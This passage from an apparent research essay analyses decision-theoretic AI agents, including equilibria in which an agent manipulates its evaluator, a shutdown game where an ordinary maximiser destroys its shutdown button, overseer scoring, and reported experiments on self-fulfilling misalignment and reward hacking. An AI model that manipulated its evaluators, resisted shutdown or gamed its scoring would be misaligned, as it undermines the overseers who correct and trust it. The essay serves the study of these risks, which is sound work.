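With two actions and two states, the kind of problem depends on the signs of L_H, honesty's lead with an unmanipulated evaluator, and L_M, manipulation's lead with a manipulated one. If each action reliably produces its own state, there are three cases:

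| Signs of the leads | Kind of problem | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Self-reinforcing | Certain honesty, certain manipulation and an unstable mixture |
| Both negative | Self-frustrating | One stable mixture |
| One positive, one negative | The same action is best at every self-prediction | Certainty of that action |

Both leads could be negative if manipulation makes people suspicious. Suppose an unsuspecting reader scores an honest report 6 and a persuasive one 8. A persuasive report makes the reader wary, and a wary reader scores an honest report 7 and a persuasive one 3. An agent that expects to be honest assumes an unsuspecting reader and would rather persuade, while one that expects to persuade assumes a wary reader and would rather be honest. If the agent persuades with probability p, its expected score is 6 + p for honesty and 8 − 5p for persuasion, so the only equilibrium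 is p = 1/3.

An ordinary maximiser would always be honest in this case, because honesty gets 6 and persuasion gets 3. The given-state agent ends up manipulating a third of its readers, even though manipulation backfires every time.

### The shutdown game

The game in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* is also self-frustrating. The AI can make 10 paperclips, destroy the shutdown button and make 9, shut itself down, or press the button and then shut down. The channel whose effects the AI ignores is whether anyone presses the button. Making 10 paperclips leads someone to press it.

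| Action | Does this lead to a press? | Score if the button is not pressed | Score if it is pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser compares what it would actually get from each action, which is 0, 5, 0 and 9, and so it destroys the button. A given-state agent has no action that it can settle on:

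- If it expects to shut down at once, it assumes that nobody will press the button, and making 10 paperclips scores 10 instead of 0.
- If it expects to press the button, it takes the press as given, and shutting down at once scores 10 instead of 5.
- If it expects to make 10 paperclips, it also takes the press as given, and shutting down at once scores 10 instead of 0.
- If it expects to destroy the button, it assumes no press, and making 10 paperclips scores 10 instead of 9.

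To find the equilibrium, let r be the imputed chance that the button is pressed. Shutting down at once is worth 10r, and making 10 paperclips is worth 10(1 − r). Pressing the button is worth 5r and destroying it is worth 9(1 − r), so neither is ever the best choice. If r is above 0.5, the agent shuts down at once, but then nobody presses the button and r should be 0. If r is below 0.5, the agent makes 10 paperclips, but then somebody presses the button and r should be 1. That leaves r = 0.5, where shutting down and making 10 paperclips are both worth 5. Of these two choices, only making paperclips leads to a press, so the agent must choose each half the time for r to be 0.5.

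The agent therefore leaves the button alone, as Taylor and Olah wanted. It computes a value of 5 for its policy but always gets 0. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, and when it makes 10 paperclips, somebody does press it. Both outcomes score 0. The two outcomes worth 10 are shutting down after a press and making paperclips without one, and neither happens. The agent's calculation includes them because it treats the press as independent of its action.

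### The value computed and the value obtained

For any self-prediction p, the two values are

Computed: Σₐ p(a) Σₑ q(e) · u(a, e)

Obtained: Σₐ p(a) Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(a, e)

The computed value pairs each action with the average state q. The value obtained pairs each action with the state that the action itself produces. If the agent is certain of its action and right about the effects, q is that state and the two values are equal. They can differ when the agent mixes, in either direction:

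| Example | Mixed equilibrium | Value computed | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown game | 50% shut down, 50% make 10 paperclips | 5 | 0 |
| Reader who becomes wary | 33% persuade | 6.33 | 5 |
| Hoboken or Secaucus | 40% Secaucus | 6 | 12 |
| Report-writing example | 60% manipulate | 5 | 7.4 |

In self-frustrating problems, each action tends to produce a state in which that action turns out badly, so the agent does worse than it calculates. The agent does better than it calculates in self-reinforcing problems, because each action comes with a state that suits it. Death in Damascus has the same numbers as the shutdown game, since both cities look worth 5 to a man who will die in whichever one he chooses.

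This can lead the agent to turn down a better option. Suppose the AI in the shutdown game had a fifth option worth 3 whether or not anyone pressed the button. It would reject that option because it computes a value of 5 for the mixture, and it would get 0 instead. A designer who judged the agent's performance by the computed value would make the same mistake.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

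With two options, H and M, there is always an equilibrium. Let p be the probability of M. If M is not ahead of H at p = 0, certainty of H is an equilibrium. If M is not behind at p = 1, certainty of M is an equilibrium. Otherwise, M is ahead at p = 0 and behind at p = 1. Its lead changes continuously with p, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The agent is indifferent there, so that value of p is an equilibrium.

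For any finite number of options, Taylor relies on a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani. Take any self-prediction p, find the options that score highest against it, and let B(p) be the set of all probability distributions that use only those options. B(p) is never empty, because some option always scores highest. It also has no gaps, because a mixture of two distributions in the set is in the set too. And if a series of self-predictions approaches a limit, and a series of best responses to them also approaches a limit, then the second limit is a best response to the first. Kakutani's theorem says that under these conditions at least one self-prediction belongs to its own set of best responses:

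There is a p\* such that p\* ∈ B(p\*), where B(p) = argmax over p′ of Σₐ p′(a) · V(a; p)

The theorem depends on allowing mixtures of actions, because the shutdown game would have no solution if the agent had to be certain of one action. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find an equilibrium. Taylor expects finding one to be computationally difficult in most cases, but notes that the definition extends naturally to distributions that are only approximately optimal.

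The theorem also does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium, or that any of them is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open problem what a rational agent should do when several options are ratifiable. One proposal, by J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett, is to compare how ratifiable they are. With two options, an option's degree of ratifiability is how much better it is than the other, given that the agent chooses it. Hoboken's degree is 10 and Secaucus's is 15, so the proposal favours Secaucus.

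For a given-state agent, these degrees are the two leads L_H and L_M. In the report-writing example they are 6 and 4, so the proposal favours honesty. But if a manipulated reader gave M a score of 10 instead of 7, M's degree would be 7 and the proposal would favour manipulation. A designer therefore couldn't rely on the proposal to pick the honest equilibrium. The decision theorist Jack Spencer also argues that it sometimes forbids an option that the agent will choose and that has better prospects than all the others.

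### The link to Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. We can turn a given-state agent's problem into a game by imagining two copies of the agent. Each copy picks an action, and its payoff is the score that action would get from an evaluator influenced by the other copy. A self-prediction is a deliberational equilibrium exactly when this game has a Nash equilibrium in which both copies use that self-prediction as their strategy.

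The two copies must use the same strategy, because they stand for a single agent and its prediction of itself. Two separate players could do much better in the shutdown game if one always shut down and the other always made 10 paperclips. Each would get 10, and neither could gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A single agent can't reach it, because it would have to be wrong about its own behaviour.

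In 1998, the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard used ratifiability to explain why players should end up in a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they don't. If each player is good at predicting the other, choosing either side is evidence that the opponent has chosen the side that beats it, so neither side is ratifiable. Flipping the coin is ratifiable for both players, and the game's Nash equilibrium is for both to flip.

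Skyrms shows that if an agent knows it will choose whatever has the highest expected value after it has finished gathering information, and knows how it will break ties, then it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. If all the players in a game have this self-knowledge, share the same initial probabilities, and already know what they are going to do, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

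The same reasoning limits what a given-state agent can believe about itself. The recommender that thought it was 10% likely to choose the inflammatory feed found the varied feed better, so it couldn't keep that estimate if it knew its own rule. But in a self-frustrating problem without a coin, Skyrms's assumptions contradict each other, because the agent has no ratifiable act to be certain of. The agent can still know that it will choose a best option, as long as it doesn't know how it will break the tie.

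*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) makes the connection precise for computer programs that predict one another. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. The paper's oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than x?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly x, the oracle may answer at random.

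This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would make the program output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at exactly 50% the oracle may give either answer. Deliberation handles Death in Damascus in the same way.

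Fallenstein and colleagues then consider programs that follow causal decision theory and use the oracle to compare their options. They prove that these programs play a Nash equilibrium whenever the oracle answers their questions correctly, and that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is an oracle that leads the programs to play it. Two correct oracles can therefore lead the same programs to behave differently. Taylor notes that an oracle of this kind could also compute a given-state agent's self-prediction. In the report-writing example, the oracle could correctly predict either honesty or manipulation, so improving the agent's self-prediction would not be enough to keep it honest.

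## Does the agent's knowledge of its own motives remove the problem?

An agent may know its motives as well as how likely it is to take each action. Since the early 1980s, some philosophers have argued that this knowledge changes what the agent can learn about the world from its own act. They developed this argument, called the tickle defence, to stop evidential decision theory from recommending odd choices in cases such as Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent that accepts it treats some facts about its evaluator as settled, much as a given-state agent does. Whether this helps depends on how the evaluator came to be in its current state.

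### The smoking lesion

The standard example supposes that smoking is harmless, and that a gene (in some versions a lesion) causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. In a version with invented numbers, half of the people with the gene get cancer, compared with 10% of everyone else, and 80% of smokers have the gene, compared with 20% of non-smokers. So smokers have a 42% chance of cancer and non-smokers an 18% chance. If cancer scores −100 points and smoking scores 10, an agent that reasons from these statistics calculates an expected score of 10 − 42 = −32 for smoking and −18 for abstaining.

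So a simple evidential agent abstains, although abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. A causal agent smokes, because smoking can't change its genes and is worth 10 points whichever genes it has.

Now suppose that the gene works by producing a craving that nobody without the gene feels. An agent that notices the craving knows it has the gene, so its chance of cancer is 50% whether or not it smokes. Smoking is then worth −40 and abstaining −50, so the evidential agent smokes too. Once the agent has noticed this craving, or "tickle", smoking gives it no further evidence about cancer. Philosophers say that the craving "screens off" the act from the disease.

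### From tickles to metatickles

People in Newcomb's problem don't usually feel anything that tells them what is in the opaque box. Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that a rational agent always knows its own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge is just as good. The predictor must base its forecast on something about the agent that also influences the agent's choice. Eells assumed that this common cause of the prediction and the choice can affect a rational agent's choice only by giving it beliefs and desires that make one act look best.

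Write T for a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and C for the common cause. Eells's assumption is that once T is known, C makes no further difference to the act:

P(a | T, C) = P(a | T, not C)

Independence works in both directions, so the act also gives an agent that knows T no further information about C. If the act is linked to the state of the world e only through C, then

P(e | a, T) = P(e | T)

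The evidential agent now uses the same probabilities for every act, as a causal agent does, and takes both boxes. Eells concluded that, in general, the evidential rule gives the same advice as causal decision theory. Eells and Sober later defended evidential theory with weaker assumptions about common causes in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986). They argued that the defence rests on the nature of rational deliberation, not of causality.

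In the "metatickle" version of the defence, the agent learns T by deliberating. A metatickle is a proposition that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires, and it changes as the agent thinks. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes Richard Jeffrey's view that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation. An act that is informative before the agent has worked out what it wants may no longer be informative by then.

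### An evaluator who only predicts

We can apply this to a variation on the report-writing example in which the reader settles on a taste before the report arrives, using a forecast of which report the system is disposed to write. The forecast is right 90% of the time, and the report doesn't affect the reader's taste. As before, H gets 8 from a reader with taste n and 3 from one with taste m, while M gets 2 and 7 respectively.

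An evidential agent that knows nothing about its own disposition treats its choice as evidence about the forecast. It computes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 for H and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5 for M, so it writes the honest report.

An agent that knows its own disposition has reason to follow it, whether it is disposed to write M or H. If it knows that it is disposed to write M, it puts the chance of taste m at 90% whatever it writes. H is then worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5 and M is still worth 6.5, so it writes M. If it knows that it is disposed to write H, H is worth 7.5 and M is worth 2.5, so it writes H.

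In general, an evidential agent that knows T values an action a at Σₑ P(e | T) · u(a, e). This is the given-state rule with P(e | T) as the imputed state, so the agent has the same kind of equilibria. Here, self-knowledge creates the bad equilibrium, because the agent would have been honest if it had known less about itself.

### An evaluator whom the act changes

M doesn't manipulate anyone in that variation, because the reader's taste was settled beforehand. When a report does change its reader, self-knowledge can't screen off the change. Suppose smoking also raised the chance of cancer by 20 percentage points. An agent with the craving would have a 70% chance of cancer if it smoked and a 50% chance if it didn't, so smoking would be worth −60 and abstaining −50. The agent learns about its genes from the craving, but the harm from the cigarettes still depends on whether it smokes.

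Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, discusses a principle from causal modelling that makes the same distinction. It implies that an intervention is independent of everything except its own effects. The contents of Newcomb's box are not an effect of the choice, but a manipulated reader's taste is an effect of the report. (Stern warns that even the contents of the box might not be independent for an agent with evidence about something further along the causal chain.)

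In the original report-writing example, an evidential agent that is sure it is disposed to write M still sees that an honest report would leave the reader unmanipulated, so it chooses as an ordinary maximiser would. Only the given-state rule makes an agent ignore the report's effect on the reader.

A real evaluator may both predict the agent and respond to what it does. A reader might know a writer's reputation, for example, and also find the new report persuasive. Suppose an accurate forecast fixes the reader's taste in a fraction c of cases and the report determines it in the rest. An agent that knows it is disposed to write M expects 7 from M. If it wrote H instead, it would expect

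3c + 8(1 − c) = 8 − 5c

M is therefore at least as good as H whenever c is 20% or more. An agent that counts every effect of its actions can then settle on M, even without a special design rule, because the reader has already partly decided.

### How much self-knowledge is enough?

Skyrms raised a difficulty for the metatickle defence. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the link between act and prediction disappears only as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. An evidential agent can get stuck before then, leaning strongly towards one box but never quite certain, because its two options have become equally good.

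Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two options are tied. Its act may still be evidence about the prediction, so it still has something to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, the probabilities of finding the money if the agent takes one box and if it takes both keep moving closer together throughout deliberation. With £1,000,000 and £1,000 at stake, taking both boxes becomes better once the gap falls below 0.1 percentage points. If the agent's self-knowledge becomes complete, it always ends up taking both.

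This doesn't work as well when the best option depends on the state. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies Huttegger's model to the man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man stays, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo if he flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so the options are equal when x + y = 0.9.

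Khan considers a man who moves both probabilities, x and y, to their average as he deliberates. Their sum never changes, so his starting point decides the outcome. If x and y start at 1% and 99%, both end at 50%, and staying beats fleeing by 5 to 4. If they start at 1% and 79%, both end at 40%, and fleeing beats staying by 5 to 4. A causal deliberator would instead settle on a slightly less than 50% chance of fleeing. Khan concludes that the two theories agree here only under very specific assumptions about how deliberation proceeds.

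The same test applies to the reader who forecasts the report. M beats H when the probability of taste m given H and the probability of m given M add up to more than 1.2. These probabilities start at 10% and 90%. If the agent moves both to 50%, they still add up to 1, and it writes H. If it learns that it is disposed to write M, it moves both to 90%, so they add up to 1.8, and it writes M. The agent's choice therefore depends on what it learns about itself, as well as how much it learns.

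David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise agents that can't tell how strong their beliefs and desires are, or whose choices are also influenced by other things. Huttegger replies that comparing the best versions of the two theories is fair, but agrees that the defence has limits. It can fail if the agent believes that a predictor knows more about how the agent chooses than the agent does. An evaluator that could inspect an AI system's internal workings might be such a predictor.

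Even partial self-knowledge can create the bad equilibrium. Suppose the agent disposed to write M puts the chance of taste m at 90% if it writes M and somewhat lower if it writes H. It will write M as long as the gap between these probabilities is less than 60 percentage points. The gap was 80 points when the agent knew nothing about its disposition, so the bad equilibrium can arise even while the agent's act is still substantial evidence of its taste.

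### Robots that can't see their own goals

The alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that the usual smoking case is inconsistent. People with the lesion are supposed to smoke more often, but if they all follow evidential decision theory, they should all abstain. Demski's post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* repairs the example with robots that feel no tickle.

Half the robots love smoking and value it at 10. The others value it at −1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and will destroy all of them, whether or not they smoke. Being destroyed has a value of −100. Each robot uses its goals to calculate the value of its options, but its stored beliefs include no information about those goals except what can be inferred from its actions. Every robot occasionally smokes by accident.

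If smoke-lovers never smoked on purpose, smoking would be no evidence that a robot was on the list, so an evidential smoke-lover would want to smoke. If they all smoked on purpose, smoking would show that a robot was on the list, so each would prefer not to. According to a calculation in the comments, smoke-lovers end up smoking 1.5 times as often as the others. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's estimated chance of destruction from 50% to 60%, which exactly cancels the 10 points of pleasure. Evidential smoke-lovers therefore almost never smoke. Causal agents would, because smoking wouldn't put them in any more danger.

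Another commenter reverses the example. A smoke-lover now gets 0 from abstaining, 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, and −90 from smoking if not. A causal agent that thinks it is 50% likely to be a smoke-lover expects −40 from smoking and abstains. An evidential agent reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it expects about 10 and smokes. The commenter thinks both examples depend on an inconsistency, because the robots use their real goals to value outcomes but not to estimate probabilities. A third commenter defends the causal agent's choice, given how little it knows, and points out that a person could notice a warm feeling at the thought of smoking, which would be a tickle, and use it as evidence.

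Demski calls this a bad agent design but not an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems. A given-state agent built this way would have to predict its own behaviour from its past actions, without consulting its goals. In a new situation that prediction could be wrong, and the agent would then attribute the wrong state to its evaluator.

### Leaving the evaluator alone

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) describes a problem that self-knowledge can't fix. In the example, someone with no technical skill owns a computer that works most of the time. It seems clear that leaving it alone won't change how well it works, and that trying to repair it will make it worse. Vassend argues that evidential decision theory can't accept both claims.

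To see why, suppose the computer works when two parts are in matching states. The first part is equally likely to be in either state, and the second copies it 90% of the time. Left alone, the computer works 90% of the time. If the owner forces the second part into either state, that part no longer copies the first, and the computer works only 50% of the time. An owner with a 10% chance of interfering should expect the computer to work 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time. Learning that they will leave it alone therefore raises the owner's probability that it works from 86% to 90%, although leaving it alone has no effect on the computer.

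An evidential theorist usually deals with a misleading correlation by finding a hidden common cause and holding it fixed, as the tickle defence does. There is no such common cause here. The overall probability is an average over the owner's possible acts. If every act other than doing nothing is worse and has some chance of happening, that average can't equal the probability for doing nothing.

Evidential theorists can reply that doing nothing is still the best option. Vassend accepts that they can reach the right answer this way, but thinks their reasoning misrepresents why it is right. The objection seems more serious for a given-state agent, because such an agent scores its options against an average of this kind. The state it imputes to the reader matches that of an undisturbed reader only if the agent is already certain that it will leave the reader alone.

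### Can an agent predict its own choice at all?

All of this assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while deciding between them. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both argued against using such probabilities. One of their arguments is about betting. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and somebody offers a bet that pays £5 if the diner orders red. A diner who cares more about the money than the wine can buy the bet for £4 and then order red. The price the diner will pay depends on how much the diner stands to gain, not on how likely red seemed beforehand, so it doesn't measure a degree of belief.

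Levi says in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that this claim is weaker than critics suppose. He and Spohn think only that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices play no useful role in deliberation, not that they are always contradictory. This objection has less force against the given-state rule, because the rule needs a self-prediction to compute the imputed state.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines arguments about betting and usefulness and finds that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. James Joyce argues that agents need beliefs about their own decisions to see themselves as free, because a free agent must believe that deciding to do something will cause it to happen. He also thinks these beliefs are self-fulfilling, which explains why they seem paradoxical. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*,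 rejects a wide range of arguments against such beliefs and suggests many possible uses for them in decision theory. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think the view that deliberation excludes self-prediction has a defensible core and that some of the dispute is about terminology.

Banning self-predictions wouldn't remove the loop, because an agent's beliefs about its evaluator can imply a self-prediction. Vassend gives the example of a student who thinks they have a 20% chance of passing whether or not they study, but a 90% chance of passing overall. These beliefs are irrational even if the student has no opinion about whether they will study, because no probability of studying could make them consistent. Similarly, if M always manipulates the reader and H never does, an agent that thinks there is a 60% chance that the reader's taste is manipulated is reasoning as if it were 60% likely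 to choose M.

A more practical worry is that an agent can use its prediction that it will fail as an excuse for failing. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) accepts some uses of self-prediction, but argues that people who expect to fall short should still give some weight to the standards a fully rational and virtuous person would follow. The given-state rule gives those standards no weight.

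### The agent's decision theory and the overseer's

The evaluator also has to estimate how good an action was, and may use a different decision theory from the agent. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that choose the action that will get the highest score from an overseer. This score is the expected value of what the designers want, given what the overseer knows.

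In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees how much money the agent received and scores the agent by that amount. The overseer then learns nothing more about the payoff from the agent's choice of boxes. An evidential agent therefore takes one box and a causal agent takes both, whichever decision theory the overseer uses.

In another version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer assumes the £1,000,000 is equally likely to be there whichever choice the agent makes, so it gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes. Either kind of agent then takes both.

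| Agent | Overseer | Choice if the overseer sees the money | Choice if the overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent should therefore have the overseer score each action before seeing its results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the action and its results, designers need to align both the overseer's and the agent's decision theories. Oesterheld left open which decision theory trained systems follow. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this question for one family of learning algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*.

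Oesterheld assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect any private information the overseer has about how to compute the score. Manipulation breaks this assumption. If an action can change the overseer's standards, both evidential and causal agents will count that change among the action's effects on their score. Scoring an action before its later results occur prevents those results from influencing the overseer, but it doesn't help with a persuasive report, because the overseer has to read the report to score it.

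## How do prior beliefs decide which equilibrium the agent reaches?

The report-writing agent can correctly predict either that it will be honest or that it will manipulate the reader. Which prediction it settles on depends on what it expects when it starts deliberating. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent moves gradually towards the options that look better, recalculating their values after each step.

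Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, describes two rules that Skyrms used for the size of these steps. One adapts a construction that the mathematician John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008) first calculates how far each option exceeds the status quo, the weighted average of the options' values:

Cov(a) = max(V(a; p) − V(status quo), 0)

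The new probability of each option is then

p′(a) = (k · p(a) + Cov(a)) / (k + Σ_b Cov(b))

The constant k sets the pace, and a higher k means smaller steps.

Suppose k = 1 and the agent starts out 50% likely to choose M, the manipulative report. Honesty is worth 8 − 5 × 0.5 = 5.5, M is worth 4.5 and the status quo is worth 5. Only honesty beats the status quo, by 0.5, so the probability of M falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 33%. At 33%, honesty is worth 6.33 and M is worth 3.67, so the probability of M falls further, to 18%.

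If the agent starts with a 70% probability of M, then M is worth 5.5, honesty 4.5 and the status quo 5.2. Because M is worth 0.3 more than the status quo, the probability of M rises to (0.7 + 0.3)/1.3, or about 77%.

| Step | Probability of M, starting at 50% | Probability of M, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

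The two agents have the same options, scores and knowledge of how reports affect readers. They differ only in their first guess about themselves, and deliberation makes that difference larger.

### Basins of attraction

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which deliberation leads to it. If p starts below 0.6, honesty is worth more than M, so p keeps falling towards 0. If p starts above 0.6, M is worth more, so p keeps rising towards 1. The unstable equilibrium at 0.6 is the boundary between the two basins.

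The boundary doesn't depend on k or on using the Nash rule. With two options, any continuous rule that seeks the good must lower p when it is below 0.6 and raise it when it is above 0.6. Skyrms's other rule, which Harper calls the Darwin dynamic, multiplies each option's probability by the option's value divided by the value of the status quo. Starting from 50%, it lowers the probability of M to 45% and then 38%. The Nash rule also lowers it, but faster.

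The choice of rule can matter when there are more options. Option X, the manipulative report with the persuasion taken out, always scores one point more than M. Suppose the agent begins certain that it will choose M. X is then worth 8 and the status quo 7, so the Nash rule raises X's probability from 0 to 50%. After two more steps, the agent is 76% likely to be honest. The Darwin dynamic multiplies each option's current probability, so an option that starts at zero stays there, and the agent would stay with M forever even though it could see that X was better.

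Prior beliefs matter much less in self-frustrating problems. The agent whose persuasive reports make readers wary has a single equilibrium, where its probability of persuading is 33%. If it starts out certain that it will be honest, the Nash rule moves that probability from 0 to 67%, 29%, 41% and then 34%. From other starting beliefs, it would reach the same equilibrium through different intermediate values.

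### Where the first prediction comes from

An agent that knows nothing about its own habits might begin by treating all its options as equally likely. If the only options are H and M, M starts at 50%, which is low enough for the agent to settle on honesty. If the agent can instead write two versions of M that differ by a comma, manipulation starts at 67%, and the agent ends up manipulating even though the reader is the same. The starting probability of manipulation therefore depends on how the options are listed, and a system that writes reports has an enormous number of options that nobody has listed.

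An agent that starts out considering its options equally likely can also end up at the worse equilibrium when there are only two options. The recommender settles on the varied feed only if it initially predicts less than an 18.75% chance that it will choose the inflammatory feed, so a recommender that starts at 50% settles on the inflammatory feed.

An agent with a history of choices can instead base its probabilities on that history. Harper discusses a rule for learning from counts, which Skyrms took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and applied to rounds of deliberation. If an agent with m options has chosen one of them n times in N trials, the rule gives that option a probability of (n + 1)/(N + m).

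If the report-writing agent applies this rule to its own record, one early mistake can be enough to keep it manipulating. With no record, it puts M at 50% and is honest. If its first report is manipulative by mistake, it puts M at 2/3, which is over the 60% threshold, so it chooses M again and the estimate rises to 3/4. After ten honest reports, it would take 16 manipulative ones in a row to push the estimate past 60%. The longer the agent's record of either honesty or manipulation, the harder it is to change its behavior.

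### Text about AI systems

A language model's expectations might also come from what people have written about systems like it. Its training text includes fiction about rogue computers and research papers about deceptive models. "Self-fulfilling misalignment" is the possibility that such text makes models behave worse.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models differed mainly in their training data about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

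The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
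| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a larger effect than bad ones, and only the effect of good examples carried over to new scenarios. The pattern was less clear after further training to make the models helpful and safe. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on text about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a baseline model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

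This is good evidence that descriptions of AI can change what a model does when it answers as an AI, but much weaker evidence for the loop in the report-writing example. The scenarios had no evaluator whose tastes the model could change, and the experiment didn't measure whether a model's expectations about itself affected its beliefs about who would score it. The documents may only have taught the models which answer an AI gives. The models were also small, and the test used single questions with two answer choices.

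A related result bears more directly on the idea that a model draws conclusions about itself from its own acts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added training documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and being bad. One explanation is that a model that cheats, and has learned that bad AIs cheat, comes to act like a bad AI. However, Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI did not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour.

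A direct test would keep the model fixed and vary only what the experimenter tells it about its own likely behaviour. The experimenter would then ask the model what its evaluator will be like and let it choose. If the loop is operating, the model's answer about the evaluator should change with what it was told about itself, and its choice should flip near a threshold.

Because of the threshold, the size of a shift in self-prediction is also a poor guide to its effect. If the 45% and 51% figures were self-predictions, an agent with a threshold of 60% would be honest at both. But an agent with a threshold of 46%, as in the version where a manipulated reader gives M a score of 10, would be honest at 45% and manipulate at 51%.

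### Should a choice depend on where deliberation starts?

Two report-writing agents with priors of 59% and 61% will become nearly certain of opposite conclusions. If those priors came from an arbitrary list of options, neither agent has evidence that the other lacks, so it is hard to see how both could be choosing rationally.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow raises a related objection to causal decision theory. In a self-reinforcing problem, a choice that is irrational under the theory becomes rational once someone makes it. Gallow defends a revised causal theory whose verdicts do not depend on the probabilities the agent assigns to its own choices.

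Skyrms's approach sometimes selects a sensible equilibrium from almost any starting beliefs. In one of Harper's examples, the first player can comply with a threat or defy it, and the second player can carry out the threat or back down. Complying is worth 0.5 to the first player, and defying is worth 1 if the second player backs down and 0 otherwise. If the first player defies, the second does better by backing down, so the threat isn't credible. The Darwin dynamic leads to defiance unless the first player begins certain that the second will carry out the threat.

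Harper's next example goes the other way. The first player can take a safe 0.6 or choose L or R. The second player can't tell L from R, and wants to answer L with l and R with r. If the answer is l, the first player gets 1 from L or 0.8 from R; if it is r, the first player gets 0 from L or 0.2 from R. If both players start with even probabilities, L and R each look worth 0.5, so the first player drifts towards the safe 0.6, and the second player never gets a reason to favour either answer. Harper argues that rational players would reach L and l, which gives the first player 1.

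Harper points out that ruling out bad first guesses, the obvious remedy, changes the theory. Players would have to reason about the game to work out which first guesses were reasonable, and that reasoning would largely determine which equilibrium they reached.

Armendt is less troubled by this dependence. He holds that a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs a person has at the time, including beliefs about what they will do. People with different beliefs often have good reason to choose differently. His view seems right when a person's prediction of their own choice rests on evidence, such as a long record of similar choices, but it is less convincing when the prediction comes from splitting one option into two.

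### The psychopath button

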